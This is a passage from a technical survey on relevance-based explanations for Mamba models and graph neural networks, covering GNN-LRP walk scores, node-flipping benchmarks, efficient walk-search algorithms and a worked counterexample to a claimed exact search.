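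For 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, most of the tokens relevant to Mamba's generated text were near the end of the input, but some were spread throughout it. To complete an album's release date, for instance, the model used dates from much earlier in the passage. Widely spread relevance doesn't prove good use of context, though. Relevance was spread more evenly for Llama-2, a transformer, than for Mamba, but Llama-2 produced nonsense on texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and most of its relevant tokens were line breaks and similar symbols.

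In another test, the model had to find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. In one case it correctly answered 6300, but the explanation attributed the last part of the number to the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". Checking only the answer would not have revealed this Clever Hans effect, in which a model is right for the wrong reason. MambaLRP also showed that Vim-S relied on a Chinese watermark in an ImageNet photograph.

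### Comparison with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of three image classifiers with eye-tracking data. The classifiers were a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-Base) and a Mamba model (ViM-Base). The gaze data came from 25 non-experts looking at birds, one radiologist reading chest X-rays and 20 people looking freely at faces.

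They turned each explanation and each gaze map into a distribution over the pixels. Overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and correlation measures whether they rise and fall in the same places. The table lists both measures for the test images, using ScoreCAM to explain ResNet-50, an LRP-based method for ViT-Base and MambaLRP for ViM-Base.

| Images | ResNet-50: overlap, correlation | ViT-Base: overlap, correlation | ViM-Base: overlap, correlation |
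|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.34, 0.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.82, −0.01 |
| Faces | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.36, −0.11 |

Stefani and colleagues seem too generous in interpreting the X-ray result as a sign that the Mamba model uses the right region but weights it differently from the radiologist. A nearly even map would also overlap strongly with a widely spread gaze and have almost no correlation with it. The Mamba model was also the least accurate on X-rays, at 64%, compared with 79% for ResNet-50 and 81% for ViT-Base.

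Each model has its own explanation method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the models from those of the methods. ScoreCAM produces a coarse map that must be enlarged and comes out smooth, like the gaze maps, while MambaLRP often highlights isolated points. MambaLRP is also the only one of the three methods that gives negative scores, which the comparison sets to zero. Stefani and colleagues describe MambaLRP as giving the output gate no relevance. If their code does the same, they tested the signal-take-all version, which did worse in the deletion tests.

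Even a better-controlled comparison would measure only whether a model's evidence lies where people look, not whether an explanation is faithful. If a classifier relies on a watermark, the correct explanation should disagree with human gaze, and one that left out the watermark might agree better. Stefani and colleagues say they don't treat human-like attention as a mark of quality. Disagreement is still useful for finding regions to delete when testing whether the model depends on them.

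### Other recent recurrent networks

There seems to be no published relevance rule for RWKV or xLSTM, two other modern recurrent designs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that their rules also apply to other models with multiplicative gates, such as RWKV, but they tested only Mamba models.

For RWKV, researchers have used attention-like weights instead. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) rewrites its recurrence as a weighted sum over earlier positions, and *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) does the same for the later RWKV-6. These weights show how strongly one position draws on another within a layer, but they don't divide the model's output among its inputs. The original RWKV multiplies the recurrence's output by a sigmoid gate, so the Taylor argument for signal-take-all should apply to that product.

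*xLSTM* (2024) extends the LSTM with exponential gates and, in one version, a memory that stores products of vectors. An exponential is never zero, so by the same argument these gates would receive no relevance. That argument wouldn't determine how to divide relevance between the factors of the products stored in memory, because both factors can be zero.

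## Scoring walks through a graph neural network

A graph neural network makes predictions from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be atoms in a molecule, words in a parsed sentence or members of a social network. Gated recurrent cells were difficult for LRP to handle because they multiply one activation by another. Similarly, every layer of a graph neural network multiplies by the graph's connections, which are part of the network's input. Scores for single nodes or edges can't show how several connections act together, so Schnake and colleagues score walks instead. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, along which information passes through the network.

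### Aggregate and combine

The network keeps a list of numbers for every node and updates all the lists in each layer. If the matrix $H_t$ holds one row per node after layer $t$, the update has two steps:

$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1} \quad\text{(aggregate)}, \qquad H_t = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_t) \quad\text{(combine)}.$$

The aggregate step gives each node a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. The matrix $\Lambda$ describes the graph, where the entry $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection between nodes $J$ and $K$, or zero if there is none. Most designs also connect each node to itself, so that the node keeps some of its own information.

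The combine step applies the same small network $\mathcal{C}_t$ to every node separately. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), $\mathcal{C}_t$ is one linear layer with a ReLU, so $H_t = \max(0, Z_tW_t)$. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), it has several layers.

The initial state $H_0$ contains each node's features, such as a word's embedding, or a constant if the nodes have none. After $T$ layers, a readout turns the final node representations into a prediction, for example by averaging them and applying a classifier.

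Information moves along one edge per layer, so after two layers a node has received information from its neighbours' neighbours. A network with $T$ layers therefore uses the graph $T$ times, which is why its output has degree $T$ in the connections if it has no biases.

### A three-node example

An example graph has three nodes in a row, A–B–C, each also connected to itself. All connections equal 1, and the features of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. The network has two layers, each with one neuron per node. All its weights equal 1, and the readout adds up the three final values.

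| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial features | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

The output is 19. Doubling the features doubles it to 38, but doubling the connections quadruples it to 76.

LRP can treat this as an ordinary network and divide the output of 19 among the initial features. A then gets 5, B gets 14, and C gets 0 because its feature is zero. Yet deleting C from the graph lowers the output to 12. C receives information from B, passes some of it back and adds its own final value to the readout, but a score for its initial feature doesn't reflect any of this.

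The difference comes from the walks. Since all connections and weights are 1, each walk contributes the feature of the node where it starts. For instance, the walk ABC carries A's feature to B in layer 1 and then to C in layer 2, and contributes 1.

| Start | Walks that avoid C | Walks that touch C |
|---|---|---|
| A, feature 1 | AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB: 4 in total | ABC: 1 |
| B, feature 2 | BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB: 8 in total | BBC, BCB, BCC: 6 in total |
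| C, feature 0 | none | CBA, CBB, CBC, CCB, CCC: 0 in total |
| All | 12 | 7 |

The relevance scores of the walks that include C sum to 7, which is how much the network's output drops when C is removed. The scores of the other walks sum to 12, the network's output on A–B alone.

Attribution to the initial features is still in use. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) adapted several image-explanation methods to graph networks in this way, and *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) applied node-level LRP with the epsilon rule to biological networks. Such scores are fine for identifying which nodes' features the prediction used, but they can be badly wrong about which nodes are necessary for the prediction.

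### From bags of edges to walks

Schnake and colleagues derive the walk scores from a Taylor expansion in the connections. They assume that the combine steps and the readout are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, as ReLU layers without biases are. They then expand the output around a copy of the graph whose connections have shrunk almost to zero. Only the terms of order $T$ survive, and the output splits exactly into

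$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{\mathcal B} R_{\mathcal B}, \qquad R_{\mathcal B} = \Big(\prod_{e}\frac{\lambda_e^{m_e}}{m_e!}\,\frac{\partial^{m_e}}{\partial\lambda_e^{m_e}}\Big) f(\Lambda).$$

Each $\mathcal B$ is a bag of $T$ edges, in which order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed. The product runs over the different edges in the bag, and $m_e$ is the number of times edge $e$ occurs in it. For each edge, the formula differentiates the output $m_e$ times with respect to the connection $\lambda_e$ and multiplies the result by $\lambda_e^{m_e}$. Dividing by $m_e!$ corrects for the repeats.

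In the example, one bag contains the connections A→B and B→A. Two walks use exactly these connections. ABA contributes 1 and BAB contributes 2, so the bag's total is 3. Another bag contains the connection A→A twice. The output includes the term $\lambda_{AA}^2$, whose second derivative is 2. Dividing by $2! = 2$ gives 1, the contribution of the walk AAA.

High-order derivatives of a neural network are hard to compute directly. Treating each layer as if it had its own copy of $\Lambda$ avoids this difficulty. The output is then linear in each copy, and the score of a bag becomes the sum of the scores of the walks it contains. Walks are also more informative than bags because they show in which layer a message passed from one node to another.

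### Nested Gradient × Input

With separate copies of $\Lambda$, the derivative of order $T$ turns into $T$ ordinary derivatives, one inside the other. Schnake and colleagues call the resulting method GNN-GI, because each step is an application of Gradient × Input. It works backwards from the output. For the walk ABC:

1. Multiply the connection B→C in layer 2 by the output's derivative with respect to it. This gives $R_{BC} = 3$, the value that B held after layer 1 and passed to C.
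2. That 3 depends in turn on the connections into B in layer 1. Multiply the connection A→B by the derivative of $R_{BC}$ with respect to it. This gives $R_{ABC} = 1$.

The same procedure gives 2 to BBC and 0 to CBC, so the scores of the three walks that end with the step from B to C add up to that step's score of 3. Removing the connection B→C from layer 2 but not layer 1 lowers the output from 19 to 16, which matches this score. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any linear graph network, the gradient score of a connection in one layer equals the effect of removing it from that layer.

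GNN-GI has the same weaknesses as Gradient × Input on any network. Its scores don't add up to the output when neurons have biases, and they become noisy in deep networks because the gradient is noisy.

### The GNN-LRP rule

GNN-LRP keeps the nested procedure but replaces each Gradient × Input step with a step of LRP. For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j\in J}\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

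Uppercase letters stand for nodes and lowercase letters for the neurons inside them. The walk passes from node $J$ to $K$ to $L$ and onwards.

- $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that has already reached neuron $k$ of node $K$ along the later part of the walk.
- $\lambda_{JK}$ is the connection from $J$ to $K$, so a node that has no connection to $K$ gets nothing.
- $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in node $J$.
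- $w^{\wedge}_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma\max(0, w_{jk})$ is the weight between the two neurons, with the extra emphasis on positive weights from LRP-gamma.
- The denominator adds up the same product over all neurons of all nodes, so the shares sum to one.
- The outer sum runs over the neurons of node $K$ only.

The restriction to $K$ is the only real difference from ordinary LRP, which would also include the relevance from every other node in the layer. The restriction makes it possible to track which nodes the relevance has passed through. The relevance of the walk is the sum of the scores of the starting node's neurons at the first layer.

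In the three-node example, all weights are positive, so the factor $1+\gamma$ cancels and GNN-LRP gives the same scores as GNN-GI. As in other networks, $\gamma$ affects the scores when contributions have opposite signs.

Schnake and colleagues justify GNN-LRP as a version of deep Taylor decomposition. Every step assumes that the relevance of a neuron is its activation times a roughly constant factor, and must pass on relevance of the same form. The rule above does so because we can pull $h_j$ out in front of the sum. A simplified rule would add up each node's contributions first and send a single number from node to node. Schnake and colleagues explain that this rule does not fit their justification, because it mixes a node's activations inside the $\gamma$ term and so loses the product form. Even with the rule above, the "constant" factor depends on the activations through several nested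 sums. Schnake and colleagues treat this dependence as weak enough to ignore, which is the same unproven step as in ordinary LRP.

Other architectures need their own versions:

- **GIN:** LRP first goes backwards through the combine network of node $K$, using ordinary rules, until it reaches the aggregated values $z_k$. Each value is a plain weighted sum of the same component in the neighbouring nodes, and the rule divides its relevance in proportion to $\lambda_{JK}h_j$.
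- **Spectral networks:** These use several connection matrices in one layer, for example powers of $\Lambda$. The rule adds up the contributions from all the matrices. The square of $\Lambda$ links nodes that are two edges apart, so a single step of a walk can skip a node.

### Computing a walk score with masks

Deep-learning software already computes derivatives automatically. GNN-LRP can use this machinery if we rewrite the forward pass so that its values stay the same but its derivatives follow the LRP rule. For a GCN, Schnake and colleagues replace the combine step with three lines:

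$$\begin{aligned}
P_t &= Z_t W_t^{\wedge}\\
Q_t &= P_t \odot \big[\max(0, Z_tW_t) \oslash P_t\big]_{\text{const}}\\
H_t &= Q_t \odot M_K + [Q_t]_{\text{const}} \odot (1 - M_K)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\oslash$ denotes elementwise division of matrices, and the software treats anything inside $[\cdot]_{\text{const}}$ as a constant when computing derivatives, as in MambaLRP.

The line for $P_t$ computes the denominators of the LRP rule. The line for $Q_t$ multiplies and divides by $P_t$, so $Q_t$ has the value of the ordinary activation, but its derivative is the derivative of $P_t$ times a fixed ratio. The line for $H_t$ selects node $K$ with the mask $M_K$, which is 1 for the neurons of $K$ and 0 elsewhere, so every activation keeps its value but derivatives can flow back only through $K$.

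With one mask per layer, the derivatives follow a single walk. If the walk starts at node $I$, its relevance is

$$R_{\mathcal W} = \Big\langle \frac{\partial f}{\partial H_{0,I}},\, H_{0,I}\Big\rangle,$$

the derivative of the output with respect to the node's initial features, multiplied by those features and summed. To score ABC, we let derivatives through only at B in layer 1 and only at C in layer 2. The derivative with respect to A's feature is then 1, and so is the score.

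Dropping the mask in one layer gives the sum of the scores of all walks that differ only in that layer. If we drop the mask in layer 1 and keep the one for C in layer 2, B's score is 4, the sum of the scores for walks BBC and BCC. If we drop both masks, B's score is 14, the same as in ordinary node attribution. The same program can produce coarse and fine explanations of a prediction, and comparing them helps check the code.

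DIG, a software library for graph networks, implements this scheme. Its documentation warns that the method depends heavily on the model and needs adapting to each new one. The code boosts the positive weights for GCNs, as the rule requires, but for GINs it mistakenly multiplies all the weights in the combine network by $1+\gamma$, whatever their sign. The common factor cancels in every layer without a bias, so the result there is LRP-0 for any value of $\gamma$. A conservation check would not catch the mistake, because LRP-0 also conserves relevance.

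The basic scheme needs one forward and one backward pass per walk. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, so later work looked for faster algorithms. The three-node path, for example, has 17 walks with two layers and 41 with three.

### Node flipping

Schnake and colleagues tested the explanations with node flipping, a removal test for graphs. It has two forms:

- **Activation:** Start from an empty graph and add nodes one by one, trying to raise the output as fast as possible. The score is the average output along the way, and higher is better.
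- **Pruning:** Start from the full graph and remove nodes one by one, trying to change the output as little as possible. The score is the average absolute change, and lower is better.

The explanation determines the order of the nodes. At each step, the procedure uses it to estimate the network's output on every candidate subgraph and picks the best candidate. The estimate is a sum over the subgraph's nodes for node scores, over its edges for edge scores, and over all bags whose edges lie entirely in the subgraph for walk scores.

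The table compares the estimates with the actual output in the three-node example.

| Subgraph | Actual output | Estimate from walks | Estimate from node scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| A, B | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| B, C | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| A, B, C | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The walk scores predict every output correctly here because the example is simple. In a real network, removing nodes can switch neurons on or off, and a readout that averages over nodes then divides by a smaller number, so the walk estimates are only approximate.

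Both kinds of score happen to rank the three nodes in the same order. This changes if we swap the features of B and C, so that A, B and C have features 1, 0 and 2. The output is now 15, and the node scores are 5, 0 and 10. Pruning by node score would remove B first, because its score is zero. But B is the only link between A and C, and without it the output falls to 3, while deleting A instead would leave 8. The walk scores reflect B's importance, since the walks that touch B account for 12 of the 15.

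Each method ranks the nodes by its own subgraph estimates, so the benchmark tests an explanation together with the formula that turns it into an estimate. This favours walk scores, whose formula closely resembles what the test measures. The advantage is fair because the walks do contain the extra information, but a good result doesn't show that a person looking at the same walks would pick the right nodes.

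In another respect, the procedure puts walk scores at a disadvantage, because it adds one node at a time and can overlook a group of nodes that matter only together. To reduce this problem, Schnake and colleagues replace some steps with simpler ones that pick a node by its own overall score.

### The 2020 benchmark

Schnake and colleagues ran both tests on several kinds of network. A small GCN, GIN and spectral network each had to distinguish two types of randomly grown graph with 20 nodes. In one type, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected nodes. In the other, they are more likely to attach to poorly connected ones, and occasionally attach to two. The nodes have no features, so the networks can use only the connections. Another GCN classified film-review sentences as positive or negative from their dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically.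 Two versions of SchNet predicted the energy and the dipole moment of molecules. The last network was the image classifier VGG-16, which can be viewed as a graph network whose nodes are positions in the image.

The main competing method was GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019. It multiplies every connection by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent until the prediction is as strong as possible. The connections with high numbers form the explanation. The benchmark also included Pope and colleagues' node attribution method, and its column below shows the LRP version.

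The activation scores come first, where higher is better. Schnake and colleagues rescaled the energy scores by a factor of 1,000.

| Activation | Node attribution | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
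| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| SchNet, energy | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |

For pruning, lower scores are better.

| Pruning | Node attribution | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 2.55 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 3.39 |
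| Synthetic, GIN | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 5.43 | 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP is best or tied for best in 13 of the 14 rows. The exception is activation on the sentiment task, where GNNExplainer scores 20.23 and GNN-LRP 20.05. That gap is small compared with their lead of almost 5 points over random order. Several of the gaps in favour of GNN-LRP are also small, such as 10.47 to 10.41 on molecular energy. The tables give no standard deviations, so it is hard to know which of the small differences are meaningful. GNN-LRP's lead on the spectral network is much clearer.

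SchNet lacks the sequence of ReLU, linear layer and ReLU that LRP-gamma needs, so Schnake and colleagues had to use LRP-0, which makes GNN-LRP the same as GNN-GI. The SchNet rows therefore don't test the LRP rules, and any advantage in them comes from scoring walks instead of nodes or edges.

The other results separate the effect of walks from the effect of the LRP rule. Adding up the GNN-LRP scores of all walks that start at the same node gives exactly the node attribution with LRP. The gap between these two methods therefore shows the benefit of walks, and the gap between GNN-GI and GNN-LRP shows the benefit of the more robust rule. Both help on every network where we can compare them. On VGG-16 the rule seems to matter more, since node attribution with LRP beats GNN-GI in both tests. On the sentiment task GNN-GI does better, so walks seem to matter more, probably because sentiment depends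 on combinations of words such as negations.

Node attribution with Gradient × Input, which has neither advantage, did worse than random order on the spectral network in both tests.

### Later comparisons

Later tests, some by members of the same group, gave more mixed results. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, repeated the activation and pruning tests on molecules and film-review sentences. They also changed the estimate for a subgraph by multiplying the score of a walk that leaves it by a factor $\alpha$ for every node outside, instead of ignoring the walk. For the subgraph A–B in the three-node example, the estimate is 12 with $\alpha = 0$, 15 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 19 with $\alpha = 1$.

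The walk scores beat GNNExplainer, gradient maps and Grad-CAM in 6 of 8 cases when each method used its best value of $\alpha$. The original estimate, with $\alpha = 0$, was not always the best, but it was close on synthetic 25-node graphs in which a known five-node pattern determines the class. The nodes outside the pattern are random, so walks that leave it carry no useful information.

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compared methods by removing the parts that each method rates as important and measuring how much the prediction changes. GNN-GI and GNN-LRP did better than most, but SubgraphX, which searches for the connected group of nodes with the highest Shapley value, did better than both. The survey recommends GNN-GI and GNN-LRP as baselines only for real-world data sets.

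He, Rafiey and colleagues describe the field as unclear, with different comparisons favouring different methods and plain gradients often doing surprisingly well. They also found that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of the gradient, so it keeps a connection if strengthening it would raise the predicted class's score and drops it otherwise, however large the effect. They tested this on a network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a node with a red majority, GNNExplainer gave a score of zero both to the blue neighbours, which count against the prediction, and to grey neighbours, which are irrelevant. Running it again for the opposite class recovered the negative evidence. The version in the 2020 benchmark may be less affected, because Schnake and colleagues used GNNExplainer's raw scores, which can be negative.

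He, Rafiey and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct explanation is a path. They infected 50 nodes in random graphs of 1,000 nodes and had a four-layer network predict how many steps separate a given node from the nearest infected one, which it did without error. For nodes with only one shortest path from an infected node, the walk with the highest gradient-based score matched that path 99% of the time. This is good evidence that walk scores can recover a route through a graph, although the case is easy because the task is simple and the network made no mistakes.

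### Walks in sentences and images

Schnake and colleagues compared the sentiment graph network with a bag-of-words model, which adds up scores for single words and ignores their connections. In a sentence where "like" follows "didn't", the bag-of-words model counted "like" as positive, while the graph network did not. The walks also showed which combinations of words mattered, such as the positive "the best movies" and the negative "boring pictures".

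Schnake and colleagues also used the walks to look for flaws in how the network reaches its predictions. The network, which classified about 77% of test sentences correctly, rated a sarcastic sentence as positive. The relevant walks were all short-range, "more entertained" dominated, and no walk connected the words that together make the sentence sarcastic. In another sentence rated as positive, the name "Hugh Grant" counted as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative, with no objective reason for either. Averaging the walk scores over the whole data set revealed a similar bias without the need to read individual explanations, with "lewis" among the most positive single words. They did not replace the names to test whether the predictions would change.

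In VGG-16, a walk shows where the network finds a visual feature and where it sends that feature. The network is too deep to score every walk, so the masks inside each block of layers were dropped, and only the points where a walk enters and leaves the block were recorded. For a picture of a teapot, the third block responded to local edges. The walks converged on parts such as the handle, spout and knob in the fourth block, and on the centre of the teapot in the fifth.

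The other picture showed an arm holding a dumbbell. Earlier work had found that image classifiers rely on the arm to recognise dumbbells, which is a Clever Hans effect. The third and fourth blocks detected the arm and the dumbbell separately, but in the fifth block the walks from both met near the wrist. A pixel heat map can show that the arm and the dumbbell are both relevant, but not that the network merges them into a single feature.

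## Computing walk scores at scale and reading them on molecules

GNN-LRP scores one walk at a time, which quickly becomes impractical in deeper networks. The three-node path A–B–C has 17 walks in a two-layer network and 19,601 in a ten-layer one. Each extra layer multiplies the count by about 2.4, close to the average number of connections per node. A graph with $M$ nodes and $d$ connections per node has about $M d^L$ walks through $L$ layers, or $M^{L+1}$ if every node connects to itself and to all the others. A 42-atom molecule connected this way has about 3.1 million walks in a three-layer network.

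There are too many walk scores for anyone to read. Most users want either the total score for a group of walks or a short list of the strongest walks, and there are algorithms that compute either one without listing every walk.

### Summing the walks inside a subgraph

The relevance of a subgraph is the sum of the scores of all walks that stay inside it. In 2022, Xiong and colleagues showed how to compute this sum in a single backward pass using the distributive law, $ab + ac = a(b+c)$. When several walks meet at a node on the way back, LRP can add up their relevance and propagate the total instead of following each walk separately.

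Let $r_J^{(l)}$ be the list of relevances of node $J$'s neurons in layer $l$, and let the matrix $T_{JK}^{(l)}$ hold the shares that the LRP rule sends from $K$'s neurons back to $J$'s. For a subgraph $S$, the rule is

$$r_J^{(l)} = \sum_{K \in S} T_{JK}^{(l)}\, r_K^{(l+1)}.$$

Ordinary LRP sums over all nodes $K$, while GNN-LRP follows one $K$ at a time. For the subgraph A–B in the three-node example, the pass runs as follows:

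1. The final values of A, B and C are 6, 8 and 5. Keep the 6 and the 8, and drop C's 5.
2. A's 6 came from A (3) and B (3). B's 8 came from A (3), B (3) and C (2). Dropping C again leaves A and B with 6 each.
3. Both of these nodes got a third of their value from A's initial feature and two thirds from B's. A therefore receives $2 + 2 = 4$, and B receives $4 + 4 = 8$.

The total is 12, the same as the sum of the eight separate walk scores. The amount of computation grows with $L|S|^2$ instead of $|S|^L$, where $|S|$ is the number of nodes in the subgraph. In code, the only change to GNN-LRP is a mask that lets derivatives through at every node of the subgraph instead of one.

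Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on subgraphs of five nodes, using an ordinary processor.

| Data and network | One walk at a time | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, 3 layers | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 5 layers | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| Molecules (MUTAG), 3 layers | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
| Film-review sentences, 3 layers | 316 s | 0.030 s |

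With five nodes, adding two layers multiplies the number of walks by up to 25, and the values in the first column grow at about that rate. The new approach took 0.2 seconds on a set of Reddit discussions where the old one failed altogether.

The speed-up involves no approximation, but the user has to choose the subgraph first. A graph of 25 nodes has 53,130 five-node subsets, so finding the best subgraph still requires a search.

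### Searching for the strongest walks

In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) search for the top $K$ walks by replacing the sum in each backward step with a maximum. They begin with neuron-level walks, which specify one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the relevance of its last neuron multiplied by one share per layer. If no share is negative, the best walk through a neuron uses the best route from that neuron to the output, so the search needs to store only one route per neuron. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path through a Markov chain in the same way.

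This argument fails when shares are negative, because two negative shares can multiply to a large positive relevance. The algorithm, called EMP-neu, therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and continues until it has found $K$ positive ones. With LRP-gamma and $\gamma \ge 0.2$, more than half of the walks it found were positive, so it usually has to find fewer than $2K$ walks.

To find the runner-up, the algorithm divides the remaining walks into groups. The first group contains the walks that start at a different neuron from the winner, the next contains those that share the winner's first neuron but not its second, and so on. The best walk in any of these groups is the runner-up. Splitting its group in the same way gives the third-best walk. With $N$ neurons per node and $\tilde K$ walks examined, the running time is of order

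$$L M^2 N^2 + \tilde K L^2 M N,$$

since the search can reuse most of its earlier results.

Node-level walks, such as ABC, are easier to read but harder to search. The score of ABC is a sum over all the neuron-level walks inside it, so many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a strong node-level one. Moving the search's maximum inside this sum would change the result.

The approximate algorithm for nodes, AMP-ave, keeps one route to the output for each node, chosen by the total relevance it leaves on the node's neurons. This would be exact if the next step back treated all of a node's neurons alike. That was roughly true on four data sets, where the columns of the share matrices had a mean cosine similarity above 0.8 to their average. Xiong and colleagues compared the results with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each set. AMP-ave found most of the true top walks at $\gamma \ge 0.2$,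 but did badly with LRP-0. It can miss top walks, but it correctly computes the relevance of the walks it finds.

The next table gives running times on a laptop processor, for synthetic graphs of 25 nodes and for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

| Method | 25 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| AMP-ave, top 25 | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 | 2.6 s | 86 s |
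| GNNExplainer (scores edges) | 0.37 s | 61 s |
| All walks | 16 s | over $10^{11}$ s (estimated) |

The last figure is more than 3,000 years.

The large graph comes from a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, in which carriers infect each neighbour with probability 0.6 at each of four steps. A graph network predicted with 82.5% accuracy who would be infected, close to the 83.1% that someone who knew the simulation's rules could reach. The true chain of infection was among AMP-ave's top five walks 94% of the time.

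A list of top walks contains only evidence in favour of the prediction. In 1,4-naphthalenediamine, a molecule known to cause mutations, the ten strongest positive walks highlighted the NH₂ groups and the carbon ring next to them, which are known to be responsible for the mutations. The full set of walks also showed carbon atoms that counted against the prediction. Running the search on the negated output should find the strongest negative walks.

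### A claim of exact search

He, Rafiey and colleagues claim that their algorithm finds the top node-level walk exactly, in about the same time as AMP-ave. It also works backwards, and for each node it stores one partial walk and the derivatives of the output along that walk. When several partial walks reach the same node, it multiplies each walk's derivatives by the node's activations, sums the products for each walk, and keeps the walk with the highest total. In their proof, they cite the standard algorithm for finding the longest path in a graph without cycles.

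That algorithm works because each path has a single length. If two paths end at the same node, the longer one stays longer when the same steps are added to both. A partial walk through nodes with several neurons instead has a list of numbers, one per neuron. The next step may depend on only some of them, so the walk with the highest total so far can end up with a lower total than another walk.

In a small example of the problem, node J has two neurons with activations 5 and 4, and sends both to nodes K and K′. Other neighbours have switched off one neuron in K and the other in K′, so K uses only J's first neuron and K′ uses only the second. J's first neuron received 1 from each of five input nodes, while its second received all 4 from input node B.

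| Partial walk | Relevance of J's two neurons | Total | Best complete walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| J→K | 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 |
| J→K′ | 0 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

The algorithm keeps J→K because 5 is more than 4, and returns a walk with a relevance of 1, but the best walk, B→J→K′, has a relevance of 4. A two-layer ReLU network can produce these numbers, so the claim that the algorithm is exact is false for nodes with several neurons.

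With one neuron per node, choosing the best partial walk is safe as long as no share is negative. A negative share can reverse the ranking. For example, a share of −1 turns partial relevances of 3 and −2 into −3 and 2.

The experiment by He, Rafiey and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they compared the results with the true paths of infection, not with an exhaustive search for the highest-scoring walks. AMP-ave recovered 91% of the true paths and their algorithm recovered 99%, both in about 8 seconds. It is also unclear why the results differ. Under LRP-0 and without biases, a neuron's relevance is its activation times its derivative, so both methods should compare partial walks by the same totals. The gap may come from biases or from how they implemented AMP-ave.

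Part of the theorem is still useful. Both searches need to visit only existing connections, and the random graphs in the experiment have about 4,000 connections among a million possible pairs.

With non-negative shares, an exact search can discard a partial walk only if another walk at the same node has at least as much relevance on every neuron. The number of remaining walks may grow quickly. A precaution that takes less computation is to find the top 25 walks with AMP-ave, instead of only the top one, and then sort them by relevance. This makes missing the best walk less likely, but still possible.

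### Relevance for any set of neurons

Any layered network has neuron-level walks, whether or not its input is a graph. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, scale the walk scores so that they add up to 1. They define the relevance of any selection of neurons, in one or several layers, as the sum of the scaled scores of the walks that pass through it.

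This lets them use the rules of probability. The joint relevance $R(a,b)$ of two neurons in different layers is the summed relevance of all walks through both, and the conditional relevance is $R(a \mid b) = R(a,b)/R(b)$. In the three-node example, the walks that end at C have a total relevance of 5/19, and those that also pass through B after layer 1 have 3/19. The conditional relevance of B given C is therefore 3/5, so B supplied three fifths of C's final value. Unlike probabilities, these quantities can be negative.

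Standard LRP and subgraph relevance are both special cases, and a single backward pass can compute the relevance of any such selection. The shares into each neuron add up to 1, so total relevance is the same in every layer and scores from different layers are comparable. However, this assigns no relevance to the biases, so the inputs get credit for what the biases contributed.

To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues switched off groups of neurons. For groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ in two layers, they measured the interaction as

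$$f - f_{\setminus S_1} - f_{\setminus S_2} + f_{\setminus S_1, S_2},$$

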